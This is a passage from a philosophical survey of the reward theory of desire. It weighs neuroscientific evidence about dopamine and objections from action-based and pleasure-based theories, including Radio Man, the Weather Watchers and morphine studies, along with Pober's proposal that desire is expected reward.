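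Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine cells in the substantia nigra, shows what happens when dopamine is missing. As the disease gets worse, people find it harder to start an action or switch to another. If the motor part of the basal ganglia gets no dopamine, they are completely paralysed. Richard Holton, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds the case of rats engineered to have no working dopamine system. They starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine.

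This is strong evidence that voluntary movement requires dopamine, but weaker evidence that it requires learning signals. Schroeder notes that some level of dopamine is necessary for movement, but that bursts of dopamine only help to release movements. A paralysed patient has lost both the steady supply and the bursts. Her paralysis doesn't show that information about reward selects people's actions, because dopamine could be necessary for movement without determining which movements people make. Schroeder has to rely on the anatomy to support that claim about selection.

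Schroeder cites three kinds of evidence that activity in the reward system causes pleasure: electrical stimulation of animals' brains, drug studies in people, and brain imaging. He locates pleasure in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. In a passage that Vlaovic quotes, he says this area has only modest connections with the areas that control the muscles. If so, pleasure and action have little effect on each other, while the reward system strongly affects both, as one would expect if it were their common cause.

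Katz found this part of the case much weaker. The imaging studies point to several regions besides the one Schroeder chose, and some leading scientists think pleasure comes before reinforcement in the chain of causes. Katz also suggested that the signals may run in loops, so that no one part of the brain comes first. Fully expected pleasures are another difficulty. If learning signals cause pleasure, the father should get none from the good report he expects from his daughter, yet he may well enjoy it.

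As part of the evidence about thought, Schroeder describes a 1996 experiment in which people learned by trial and error whether pictures predicted rain or sunshine. People with amnesia improved almost as fast as healthy people, though they couldn't recall what had happened. People with Parkinson's disease recalled it normally but kept guessing almost at random. So the loss of dopamine seems to impair a gradual kind of learning that affects judgements as well as movements. This falls well short of showing that the reward system is why Nora's mind keeps drifting back to tea. Koi describes the overall evidence as "robust but not conclusive", which seems fair for action but a little too strong for feeling and attention.

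### Whether desire is a single kind

The method behind the first premise doesn't always find a single kind. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Pober reports that Paul Griffiths, who developed the method for emotions, concluded that "emotion" covers at least two kinds of state and that scientists should stop using the word. "Vegetable" doesn't match any single botanical kind either, but cooks use the word perfectly well.

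On holistic theories, a creature has a desire if enough of the familiar features are present, which makes "desire" more like "vegetable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight examples of these features. Functionalists such as David Lewis look for an internal state with enough of the right causes and effects, while interpretationists such as Donald Davidson look at the behaviour of the whole creature. Neither approach requires one system in the brain to be responsible for all the features.

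Suppose an animal searched for water, enjoyed drinking it and kept thinking about it, but was born with all its habits fixed and never learned from reward. A holistic theorist would say it wants water. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say it doesn't, which is hard to accept.

Their best reply is that the reward theory explains why the familiar features usually occur together, while a holistic theory only lists them. But a holistic theorist can agree that the reward system causes people to pursue, enjoy and think about the same things, and still deny that this system is what desire is. The word "flu" names the infection behind a set of symptoms, so a person can have flu without any symptoms, whereas "fever" names a symptom, whatever its cause. The first premise requires "desire" to name an underlying cause, as "flu" does. Neuroscience can't settle whether it does, because both sides can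 accept all the neuroscience.

The comparison with flu has some merit, since people do say that someone wanted a promotion all along and realised it only when she got it. But Schroeder goes much further and concludes that no desire is ever conscious. On this view, the longing people feel is an effect of the desire rather than the desire itself. Burdman thinks there is plenty of apparent evidence against this, and points out that the same science is compatible with the more drastic conclusion that brains contain states that assign value and drive learning, but nothing that matches the ordinary idea of a desire.

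### Why learning and not pleasure

Carolyn Morillo used the same method in 1990 and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. She also thought that the dopamine system causes people's actions, but she identified its activity with pleasure. Schroeder replies that pleasure is only one of the system's effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats that have lost the system still seem to enjoy tastes.

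This is good evidence against Morillo, but it doesn't show that learning defines the system. Dopamine also helps release movements, and Schroeder distinguishes this immediate effect from its slower effect on habits. A defender of the action-based theory could say that the immediate effect is the essential one.

Schroeder's best reason for choosing learning is the firing pattern of the dopamine cells. They seem to track the difference between received and expected reward, which is what a learning system needs. A system that only released movements or caused pleasure would have no obvious need to subtract the expected reward. The third premise is therefore only as secure as the prediction-error account of dopamine.

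### Whether desires only pass through the system

Holton accepts for the sake of argument that all desires need the dopamine system to produce action. It doesn't follow that all desires are located there, just as every letter in a town may go through the post office without being written there. Holton suggests that some desires belong to the reward system, while others come from judgements about what would be best. Since Arpaly and Schroeder say that producing action isn't essential to desire, facts about how desires produce action are especially weak evidence of where desires are located.

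Holton suspects that there are two kinds of intrinsic desire because of self-control, which most scientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex and not to the dopamine system. He thinks that if all intrinsic desires were of one kind and in one place, it would be mysterious why some influence self-control while others don't.

Schroeder's 2017 chapter suggests a reply, although it mainly argues against T. M. Scanlon, who holds that judgements about reasons are the only source of intentional action. If Scanlon is right, these judgements must either bypass the reward system or somehow involve it.

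Schroeder finds two ways of bypassing it. The cortex might activate a movement so strongly that the basal ganglia can't hold it back. This seems to happen in Tourette syndrome, and people with the syndrome often feel that their urges to tic are not their own. Or a thought might release a movement through existing connections in the basal ganglia, whatever the reward signal is at the time. Schroeder identifies this with habit, because earlier dopamine signals built the connections. He argues that ordinary intentional action isn't much like a tic or a habit.

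A woman with severe Parkinson's disease can still say that she has good reason to get up. It is much more natural to think that she makes this judgement and can't act on it than that she is mistaken about her own mind. But she would be mistaken if judgements about reasons were themselves events in the reward system, because the disease would have taken away her ability to make the judgement.

Scanlon's defenders could instead make a weaker claim, that a thought about reasons is a sincere judgement only if it is connected to the reward system. Schroeder replies that mere perceptions have the same connection. The taste of a mango can affect the dopamine cells and lead someone to take another slice without any judgement about reasons. Scanlon's defenders could say that taking the slice isn't a real action. Schroeder admits that neuroscience can't refute this, but he considers it a serious drawback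 of their position.

All this works better against Scanlon than against Holton, who never said that judgements can work without the dopamine system. Suppose a man judges that he ought to visit a sick colleague, and the judgement moves him to go. If representing the visit also raises his learning signals, Arpaly and Schroeder can say that he has a desire in their sense, wherever it came from. If the judgement moves him without affecting those signals, Holton has an example of a desire that the theory leaves out. Schroeder's account of the brain allows for this second case, since thoughts reach the basal ganglia directly as well as through the reward system. He attributes the direct route to habit, but a new judgement about an unfamiliar situation doesn't look much like a habit.

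The Parkinson's case is also awkward for Schroeder's own theory. The paralysed woman presumably still wants to get up. If she no longer produces any learning signals, nothing she represents can contribute to them, and the theory implies that she wants nothing. Schroeder can answer that the substantia nigra supplies only half of the reward system's output. The ventral tegmental area supplies the other half, so she may still have learning signals, and therefore desires, that no longer lead to movement. But he would have to say that a person who lost both halves had no intrinsic desires, even if they seemed to be pleading for something.

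Holton also objects that the theory is a kind of psychological egoism, the view that people always act for their own benefit, because the theory makes every action depend on a reward for the agent. This objection is less persuasive, because in the technical sense of "reward", the father's reward is his daughter's success. He has probably never heard of a learning signal, and he doesn't want her to succeed so that he can have one.

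### If dopamine does another job

The theory would hold even if other cells turned out to produce the learning signals, because the definition of reward doesn't depend on dopamine. In a passage that Vlaovic quotes, Schroeder allows even inorganic parts to play the role that neurons play in human learning. A desire's strength would still be its power over learning.

The argument for the theory would be harder to defend, because the best evidence for its second premise is about dopamine. If the learning signals come from somewhere else, the findings about paralysed patients and starving rats no longer show that the system behind reward learning also causes action. Arpaly and Schroeder would need new evidence that reward learning and action have a common cause.

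If Berridge is right that dopamine makes things attractive to an animal, the reward theory faces a different problem. The dopamine system could still be the common cause of much that people associate with desire, but learning would not define it. The natural-kind method would then favour a theory on which wanting something means finding it attractive in Berridge's sense, which is closer to the action-based theory than to Arpaly and Schroeder's.

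If Jeong and colleagues are right, dopamine drives learning by marking events whose causes are worth finding out. Arpaly and Schroeder might then say that to desire P is to treat P as such an event. They would have to add something to this, because an animal also has good reason to learn what causes pain, which it doesn't desire. They would also need a new measure of a desire's strength, because the present one depends on how much P adds to received reward in the prediction-error formula.

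## Whether desire can come apart from action and pleasure

On the reward theory, action and pleasure are usual effects of desire, not parts of it. So we should be able to find, or at least imagine, desire without motivation to act, desire without pleasure, and motivation to act without desire. Philosophers have tested the action-based and pleasure-based theories on many such cases, some imaginary and some from experiments on people and rats.

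### Acting without wanting

Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that he will double fault if he serves in a certain way. The belief makes him so tense that he serves that way. He therefore tends to do what he believes will bring about a double fault. The usual action-based theory of desire seems to imply that he wants to double fault, which is plainly false.

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend a version of the theory that avoids this result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For them, a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, as a heart's function is to pump blood. Although the player's belief causes a double fault, causing one is not the belief's function.

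Habits and intentions also move people to act. Leonard Katz, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, took this to be the strongest of Schroeder's objections to action-based theories. Suppose a man who has just moved house absent-mindedly drives to his old address after work. He doesn't want to go there, but he also isn't doing what he believes will get him home, and he turns round as soon as he notices. A theory that includes belief can therefore exclude his habit. Intentions are harder to exclude, since a woman who intends to have a tooth out will do whatever she believes it takes. The action-based theorist can answer that she does want it out, as a means to stopping the pain.

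Warren Quinn's Radio Man, from *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), is a harder case. He is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not in order to hear anything. Unlike the absent-minded driver, he can be guided by his beliefs. If a radio is unplugged, he looks for a socket. He fits the more careful action-based theory, yet many people hesitate to say that he wants the radios to be on.

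Quinn asked whether such a state could give someone a reason to turn on radios, and he thought it couldn't. Someone could agree with him and still call the state a desire, though a pointless one. A child's desire to touch every railing on the way to school is easy to understand, but children usually enjoy touching the railings or feel bothered if they miss one. Radio Man seems to lack everything that normally accompanies a desire except the push to act.

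Another problem, which Katz mentions, is that action-based theories ignore the felt difference between being drawn to something and wanting to get away from something else. Smith, who wants the Republican to lose, and Jones, who is averse to having a Republican in office, might canvass for the same candidate on the same evenings with equal energy. If a desire is only a tendency to act, it is hard to say how their attitudes differ, although one of them will feel joy on election night and the other relief.

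### Wanting what no action could bring about

People also seem to want things they can't do anything about. For example, a student might want pi to be a rational number, and a miserable man might want never to have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

The last example is the most interesting because the desire isn't about the past or mathematics and could easily be satisfied. Suppose a son wants his father to love him unconditionally. He could try to win his father's love by doing well at school, but love that depended on his doing well would not be what he wanted. If his father does love him unconditionally, the son gets what he wants without having brought it about.

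One reply is that these attitudes are only wishes. In her Metapsychology review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Christina Behme thought that the action-based theory could avoid most of Schroeder's counterexamples if its defenders restricted it to desires in a narrow sense that excludes wishes and hopes. She added that Schroeder might count his own theory's broader scope in its favour.

But the difference between wishes and desires may not be deep enough to support this reply. Suppose a woman believes that her brother drowned, and wishes he were alive. Then a letter suggests that he may be in a hospital abroad, and within minutes she is phoning hospitals. It is natural to think that she wanted the same thing all along and has only now found something to do about it. If she had only a wish before the letter, she acquired a new desire merely by changing her mind about a fact.

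David Wall's reply (2009) handles her case better. He suggests that a person can be disposed to act even if a reasonable person is unlikely to act on that disposition, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The woman was disposed to do whatever she believed would help her brother, but until the letter came she believed that nothing would. Similarly, the student might well chant if he came to believe that chanting would make pi rational. The reply works less well for the son. To act on his desire, he would have to believe that something he did would make his father love him no matter what he did. He might believe this in a moment of confusion, but it seems odd for his desire to be loved to consist in what he would do while confused.

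### The Weather Watchers

In 1994 Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, went further and imagined creatures that can't act at all. His Weather Watchers think and feel but have never been able to move, and they care a great deal about the weather. Tan describes them as hopeful on a sunny day, delighted at the prospect of light showers and frightened by a thunderstorm. It seems natural to say they want sunshine.

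Wall's reply doesn't help much here. A man in handcuffs may still be disposed to scratch his nose, so Tan is wrong to argue that nobody can be disposed to do what they are unable to do. Tan's reason is that people would otherwise be disposed to levitate and to walk through walls. But the man in handcuffs has muscles and a brain that normally controls them. The Weather Watchers have never had either, and how they would behave if someone gave them limbs would depend on how that person connected the limbs to their minds. Millikan and Papineau also can't easily say that the creatures' states have the function of producing action if none of their ancestors ever acted.

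The Weather Watchers are a strong objection to action-based theories, but they are not an argument for the reward theory. Strawson used them to support a pleasure-based theory, since their pleasure and displeasure are what make them seem to have desires. He also thought that a state can be about something only if it involves consciousness, and that pleasure is the conscious state most closely connected with desire. His description doesn't require the creatures to learn. If they never learned from reward, they would be like the animal born with all its habits fixed, and Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that they want nothing. Tan assumes that sunshine is a reward for them because they delight in it, but that doesn't follow on the technical definition of reward.

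### Working for a drug without enjoying it

Schroeder objected to the pleasure-based theory by arguing that pleasure fades more than desire does in mild depression. A depressed father may get little joy from his daughter's success and still want it as much as ever.

Katz found this unconvincing because pleasure theorists were mainly thinking of occurrent desires, which may fade along with pleasure. Katz also thought that Schroeder had chosen a weak, egoistic-sounding version of the theory, on which people act for pleasure they will feel later. Moritz Schlick held instead that people act because the thought of an outcome pleases them now, and the outcome can be someone else's good.

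Experimental evidence avoids some of this dispute. *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment with five volunteers who had injected heroin in the past. Each weekday, the volunteers could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light flashed after every 100 presses. Each dose was available for a week, so the volunteers had several chances to learn what it was like.

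The participants didn't keep working for placebo injections. Four of the five kept working for injections containing 3.75 mg of morphine, and all five did for 7.5, 15 and 30 mg. They also reported how the drug made them feel, whether they liked it and what they thought it was. They said they liked the drug and identified it as "dope" only at the highest dose. Their reports about the middle doses were inconsistent, and those about 3.75 mg were no different from those about the placebo.

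Tan writes that the volunteers rated the low dose as worthless in a separate study. But Lamb and colleagues collected the volunteers' reports during the same experiment, and found only that the low dose felt like a placebo. Tan also considers whether the volunteers enjoyed believing that they were getting morphine. If so, they should have worked for the placebo too.

Robinson and Berridge (1993) rule out the possibility that the volunteers worked to avoid feeling ill, because they had no withdrawal symptoms when they received naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. Robinson and Berridge also describe similar experiments by Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin, in which cocaine users reliably chose 4 mg of cocaine over a placebo although they reported no effect from it. The users often insisted that they had sampled both options equally and that both were placebos.

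Even when people do feel something, their pleasure can also vary without a matching change in effort. In *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (2000), Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which the drug pergolide made cocaine users report a weaker high and a greater wish for cocaine, but they took the same amount. In another, people were willing to work equally hard for certain doses of heroin whether they sniffed or injected it, but they reported very different highs.

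These results are strong evidence that people will work for things they don't consciously enjoy, but it is less clear that they want those things. A defender of the pleasure-based theory could say that the volunteers, like Radio Man, were driven to press the lever without desiring anything. This reply is tempting because the cocaine users denied having preferred the cocaine at all. Lamb and colleagues also recorded lever presses and feelings, not learning signals, so their experiment doesn't show directly that the morphine was a reward in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense.

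A follow-up experiment gives some reason to call the state a desire. Heishman, Schuh and colleagues (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let five men choose between working for morphine and working for money. The men worked more for morphine and less for money as the dose went up. When the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2 per completed round of presses, the men worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working before, but no less for the highest. Their motivation for the low dose behaved much more like a weak desire, which a better alternative can outweigh, than like a stutter, which doesn't become less frequent when someone offers more money for doing something else.

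Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) found a similar gap in rats. When they sent a weak electric current into the lateral hypothalamus, deep in the brain, the rats ate. To find out whether the rats enjoyed the food, Berridge and Valenstein watched their faces. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and they gape at bitter tastes. Robinson and Berridge give good reasons to treat these reactions as signs of liking. Hunger makes a rat react more positively to sweetness, fullness makes it react less positively, and a rat that has been ill after a sweet taste reacts to it with disgust.

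If the current made rats eat by making food taste better, as hunger seems to do, their positive reactions should have increased, but they didn't. Tan says the rats showed no signs of enjoyment at all, whereas Robinson and Berridge report only that the current didn't increase liking. This weaker result is enough to show that the extra eating didn't come from extra pleasure.

However, the experiment is risky evidence for anyone who also relies on Radio Man. The rat eats because of an electric current without liking the food any more, much as Radio Man turns on radios for no reason. If Radio Man shows that a push to act isn't a desire, the rat may have no new desire for food either. A philosopher who thinks only the rat has a desire needs to explain what it has that Radio Man lacks. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that food raises the rat's learning signals, but the rat's facial expressions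 and appetite don't show whether it does.

### What pleasure represents

Schroeder's theory of pleasure is meant to explain why pleasure usually accompanies desire without being part of it. He thinks that pleasure is a kind of sense, like sight or hearing, and that it represents a net increase in the satisfaction of one's intrinsic desires relative to expectation, while displeasure represents a net decrease.

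The father in the earlier example desires his daughter's success with a strength of 1 and a win by his football team with a strength of 0.2. On the same afternoon, she gets an exam result and the team plays. If he thinks each has an even chance of success, he expects 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. She passes and the team loses, so he gets 1. The change is +0.4, and he should be pleased on the whole. But if he had been certain that she would pass, he would have expected 1 + 0.1, or 1.1. The change would then be −0.1, and he should feel slightly displeased.

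If this theory is right, desire can't be pleasure, because pleasure represents how well desires are satisfied, as a thermometer reading represents the temperature. Pleasure can also be inaccurate. When a man enjoys imagining a promotion, or feels wonderful after taking a drug, his pleasure represents his desires as better satisfied than they are.

Katz thought the theory arbitrary even given Schroeder's own account of the brain. Schroeder thinks that dopamine signals normally cause pleasure, and that pleasure gets its content from the information they carry. But dopamine cells respond to newly predicted rewards as well as to present ones, and also to novelty and uncertainty. Katz cited a finding that 14% of these cells fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal seems to have some chance of control. He concluded that the signals represent opportunity or challenge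 more than they represent satisfied desires. He also complained that Schroeder didn't discuss pleasantly relaxed moods, in which nothing seems to be going better than expected.

Carolyn Morillo took desires to be episodes of pleasure. Part of her argument was that desires explain actions. "She ate because she wanted to" should mean more than that she had a tendency to eat, so a desire must be something separate from the action. On her view, the volunteers who worked for 3.75 mg of morphine either had a pleasure they didn't notice or had no desire.

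In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers also explains desire in terms of pleasure. He thinks that pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly how good something is for a creature's survival and reproduction, though it doesn't represent it as adaptive value. On his view, when Nora imagines drinking tea, her brain evaluates the imagined outcome and responds with a little pleasure, which becomes part of the thought, and this pleasant thought is her desire. Carruthers argues that philosophers who explain pleasure in terms of desire have it backwards. Many of them say that a pleasure is an experience one wants to continue, but someone who takes pleasure in finishing a boring job rarely wants the experience to continue. Schroeder's theory doesn't have this problem, because on his view finishing the job is pleasant if it satisfies the desire to be rid of the job.

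Carruthers has more difficulty explaining the football fan's joy at a win. If pleasure is correct only when its object has adaptive value, the joy is apparently a mistake, since the win does nothing for the fan's survival. On Schroeder's view, the joy is accurate because the fan wanted his team to win. That seems the better result, although Carruthers could say that winning mattered more to our ancestors than it does to us.

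Carruthers can explain the morphine experiment, however, because he thinks pleasure can be unconscious. His example is the signals the gut sends to the brain when it detects sugar and fat. Anselme (2016) similarly argues that liking, as well as wanting, depends on processes below the level of consciousness. So the volunteers may have had a pleasure they couldn't report. Schroeder can't accept this explanation, because he holds that pleasure is always conscious.

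This saves the pleasure-based theory from the experiment but brings it closer to Schroeder's. Most people drawn to the pleasure-based theory like it because they think a desire has to involve feeling something. An unconscious pleasure involves no feeling, and Carruthers describes the gut's signals as reward signals that help animals learn what to value. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the signals produced by merely thinking of an outcome, which guide choice, are more important than the signals that drive learning.

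### A creature that only learns

The reward theory has an odd consequence of its own. Imagine a creature that can't move and feels neither pleasure nor displeasure, but can represent the weather. Representing sunshine raises its learning signals. Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that this creature wants sunny days, even though it isn't sad when clouds appear, would never try to do anything about them, and feels no urge to jump for joy when the sun comes out.

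Such a creature might learn to detect the breaks in the clouds that come before sunshine, like the rats whose brains adapted to a tone while they did nothing. But this improvement in its perception doesn't suggest that sunshine matters to it.

Michael Bratman raised a version of this objection against Dretske in 1990, and Andrew Brook and Noa Latham raised others against Schroeder in 2006. Schroeder concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the consequence "can be hard to swallow". Our ordinary idea of desire is about actions and feelings, and the creature has neither.

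Katz's complaint about standing desires makes the objection more specific. Arpaly and Schroeder begin with standing desires and treat longings and urges as their effects. Katz thinks the pleasure theorists began instead with occurrent desires, such as longings and urges, and counted a standing state as a desire because of its connection with them. On this view, a father wants his daughter to do well even while he is asleep because he tends to hope and worry about her when he is awake. The creature never hopes or worries about the weather, so its standing state would not be a desire.

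Schroeder replies that reflecting on the concept of desire doesn't settle what desire is. If desires are a natural kind, like water, they can lack the features by which people recognise them.

The reply is consistent, but it weakens Schroeder's case against the action-based theory, which also depends on what people find it natural to say. He expects his readers to agree that someone can want pi to be rational without being disposed to do anything about it. If ordinary judgements about desire can't refute the reward theory, an action-based theorist can ask why they should refute hers. She might say that science has shown that desires are states that produce action, and that the student's attitude to pi is therefore not a desire. Behme similarly suggests that the action-based theory could be true of a limited range of cases without being necessarily true.

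Schroeder could treat all these cases alike and rest his argument entirely on the neuroscience. The student and the Weather Watchers would then only help readers see that desire might be separable from action. This would be the most defensible position, but the theory would be only as strong as the evidence that learning, rather than movement or pleasure, defines the reward system.

Radio Man tests how far learning signals matter when the other signs of desire are missing. Suppose that whenever he sees a radio come on, his learning signals rise above what they would otherwise have been, but he still feels no pleasure and sees no point in it. On the reward theory, he now has an intrinsic desire for radios to be on, whereas without the signals he had only a disposition to turn them on. Since Arpaly and Schroeder think to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, he presumably also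 turns them on for a reason, though they needn't say it is a good one.

In an ordinary human brain, the signals would have other effects. He would start to notice silent radios across the street, and he would probably feel pleased when one came on and let down when it didn't. His behaviour would then look like an unusual hobby, and few people would deny that he wanted the radios on. But Arpaly and Schroeder say a desire can exist without these effects. If the only difference is that an unconscious signal adjusts his dispositions, his behaviour is no easier to understand than before, and someone who doubted that the original Radio Man had a desire has little reason to change her mind. She would accept that he now wants the radios on only if she already believed that desire is the natural kind Arpaly and Schroeder take it to be.

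## Desire as reward received or as reward expected

The reward system computes both the reward received and the reward expected, and a desire could be a state of either computation. Arpaly and Schroeder choose the first, so on their theory what a person wants depends on what her reward system treats as rewarding when she gets it. Pober keeps most of their theory but chooses the second, so that what she wants depends on what her reward system predicts will be rewarding. The choice makes little difference to most desires, because people's expectations usually end up close to the rewards they receive. It matters when the expectation is wrong, and addiction is the most important example.

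### Frog legs and a candy bar

Pober's first case is Marge, who has never eaten frog legs. She believes she will hate them, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host. She loves the taste, finishes her plate, and orders them on later occasions. His second case is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a boy. Years later he buys one on a whim. The wrapper reminds him how good they were, and his mouth waters as he opens it, but when he bites into the bar he finds it far too sweet.

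If an expected treat is worth 1, the two cases are mirror images.

| | Expected reward | Received reward | Signal | Wanted it beforehand, on the reward theory | Wanted it beforehand, on the revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge and the frog legs | 0 | 1 | +1 | Yes | No |
| Homer and the candy bar | 1 | 0 | −1 | No | Yes |

Pober thinks the reward theory is wrong about both Marge and Homer. It seems more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs at dinner and that Homer very much wanted his Milky Way. In his review of Arpaly and Schroeder, Richard Holton similarly says that people try a new food, find it rewarding, and form an intrinsic desire for it.

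But Pober also suggests that Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge and Homer were mistaken about what they desired. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Perhaps Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Since many of the representations that affect the reward system are unconscious, it would not be surprising if people often misidentified what they want.

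This works well if the manufacturer has changed the recipe, but less well if the bar tastes the same as always and Homer has changed. In that case he gets the taste he was longing for, and it still isn't rewarding. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that he really wanted to enjoy himself, but if they said this every time someone was disappointed, they would come close to the view that people only want pleasure.

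Marge's case is less damaging, because intuitions about cases like hers depend on what the person turns out to want. A woman might think she stopped caring about her estranged sister long ago, and expect to feel nothing whatever happens to her sister. If she then hears that her sister has recovered from a serious illness and is overwhelmed with relief, most people would say that she had cared all along, even though her reward system may have been as unprepared for the news as Marge's was for the frog legs.

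### What the revised theory says

According to Pober's final definition, to desire P is to expect P to be rewarding, where the expectation comes from the part of the reward system that computes expected reward. A standing desire for P is a readiness to respond to learned signs of P with a learning signal. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds this way to signs of juice, such as the light in Schultz's experiments. The desire is for the juice, even though the light sets it off.

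Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish intellectual expectations, which are beliefs, from "visceral" ones, which are feelings that reflect what the reward system predicts. Marge's expectation was a belief, while Homer's was visceral, as his watering mouth showed. Pober counts only the reward system's own predictions as desires. So a man whose doctor convinces him that he would love swimming doesn't yet want to swim if he feels no anticipation when he thinks about it.

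Expecting P to be rewarding isn't the same as expecting P to happen. Jack, the stamp collector, is sure that he will never get the rare stamp. He can still want it on the revised theory, because any sign that it was on its way would raise his expected reward at once.

Signs of this sort are very common. Pober points out that the dopamine cells of Schultz's monkeys responded when the juice arrived, before the monkeys drank it. If drinking is the real reward, the arrival of the juice was already a sign, probably because the monkeys had tasted juice before. The yellow skin of a banana becomes a sign in the same way. So the revised theory leaves out only a few of the desires that the original includes, mainly desires for things that people have no idea they will like.

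It is easy to tell the sign from the reward when the desire is for food, but not with other desires. A father who wants his daughter to succeed only ever receives news of her success, such as a letter from her school. If the letter is only a sign, it is unclear what would count as receiving the reward. If the letter counts as receiving it, then a monkey could equally be said to receive its reward on seeing the juice, before drinking it. Both theories need to distinguish signs from rewards, but Pober needs the distinction more, since he defines desire by the link between a sign and something directly rewarding.

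### The timing argument

Pober's main argument doesn't rely on anyone's intuitions about frog legs. Since he and Arpaly and Schroeder agree that desires are states of the reward system, he asks which of its states cause what desires cause:

1. Desires typically make people try to get things, so they have to operate before people get them.
2. Received reward responds to a thing only when a person gets it, while expected reward responds as soon as she notices a sign of it.
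3. So the occurrent desires that move people to act are activity in the expected stream, Pober's term for the ongoing computation of expected reward.
4. An occurrent desire is a standing desire in its active state, as a lit bulb is the same bulb switched on.
5. So standing desires are states of the expected stream too.

Both computations run all the time. The second step is about when a particular thing could change each of them. When Nora sees the tin and gets up to make tea, no tea has reached her yet, so the tea can't have changed her received reward.

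Imagining tea may already be slightly rewarding, in which case received reward changes before Nora drinks any. But this doesn't help Arpaly and Schroeder much, because a small reward from daydreaming about tea explains why she goes on daydreaming better than it explains why she goes to the kitchen.

The fourth step is easier to resist. Arpaly and Schroeder already treat longings and urges as effects of desire, so they can say that Nora's standing desire for tea is located in one part of the reward system and moves her by way of another. Similarly, a peanut allergy is a lasting state of the immune system, even though the rash it causes is on the skin. The expected value of tea for Nora is 1 because the value she received from it in the past was 1, so the received value is still a cause of her getting up, though a more distant one.

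Pober's best response is to point to Homer, who still expects a reward he no longer receives and whose behaviour follows the expectation. If Milky Ways are now worth nothing to him and his learning rate is 0.2, his expectation would fall from 1 to 0.80 after the first bar, 0.64 after the second and 0.51 after the third. After ten bars it would still be about 0.11. On the revised theory, his desire fades over those ten bars. On the original theory, his desire was gone before he bought the first one, and something other than a desire for Milky Ways explains why he keeps buying them.

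That is a good reason to think that expectation is the immediate cause of action. Arpaly and Schroeder can accept this, since they say that expected reward has motivational force. It doesn't follow that desire is the expectation, because they are looking for a common cause of actions, feelings and thoughts, and expectation alone doesn't explain the feelings. Homer is disappointed because he expected 1 and received 0. If he had received 1, the same expectation would not have led to disappointment.

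Haas defends a "valuational" theory, on which a creature desires P if unconscious processes assign P either a reward or an expected value. On this theory, Homer wanted the bar. The theory also covers instrumental desires, which the reward theory leaves out. For example, wanting to grind coffee beans counts as a desire because grinding has a high expected value.

This breadth is a problem for anyone who wants to base praise and blame on desire. A shopkeeper who is honest only because honesty brings in customers may assign honesty a high expected value, and so may one who cares about honesty for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder need to tell the two apart. Haas could do so by asking which shopkeeper also assigns honesty a reward, but then reward is again what makes a desire intrinsic. Haas also suggests that philosophers might eventually talk about reward and expected value instead of desire.

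### Whether a desire can be a prediction

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea, because expected reward is a prediction and can be false, while desires, they write, "are neither true nor false" (quoted by Pober). If Homer's reward system predicts that the bar will be worth 1 and it turns out to be worth 0, the prediction was wrong. Received reward can't be wrong in this way. His system makes the bar unrewarding for him by giving it a value of 0, so there is no further fact about how rewarding it was that the system could have missed.

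This is again the idea of direction of fit, that beliefs should fit the world and the world should fit desires. Pober replies with a distinction from Bence Nanay's *Mental Imagery* (2023). Intrinsic direction of fit concerns how a representation relates to what it represents, while extrinsic direction of fit concerns how a creature uses the representation. Nanay thinks that all representations describe the world, and so have the same intrinsic direction of fit and differ only in their use.

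Pober's example is a man who believes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. His belief and his desire have the same content, which is true or false depending on whether the sun shines. If he wakes to a grey sky, he should give up the belief, but he needn't give up the desire. If he had a machine that controlled the weather, he should use it. So a desire can have the same content as a prediction, as long as people don't treat it as they treat their predictions.

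The reply shows that a state can be a desire even if its content could be false. But the example is about whether it will be sunny, while the expected stream predicts how rewarding things will be. When such a prediction fails, the reward system revises it, just as the man revises his belief. Homer's expectation falls from 1 to 0.80 because the bar was disappointing. So even if use is what matters, expected reward looks rather like a belief.

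Pober could answer that the expectation leads Homer to go to the shop, which changes the world to suit him, and that the reward system later corrects the expectation. This answer seems right, but it means giving up the idea that a desire has only one direction of fit.

Others have given it up for different reasons. Carruthers holds that desires represent how valuable an option is, so they can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. On his view, the world is supposed to fit mainly the intentions that result from desires. Andy Clark's *Beyond desire?* is more radical. Clark thinks the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals, and that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape those predictions. Pober doesn't need so ambitious a theory, since he is only talking about predictions of reward.

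### Desires that learn

Peter Railton gives the fullest defence of the view that desire has both directions of fit, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire*. For him, a desire for P has several parts. A person favours the idea of P to some degree. This leads her to expect that P will be satisfying, and motivates her to bring P about. If P turns out better or worse than she expected, she comes to favour it more or less than before.

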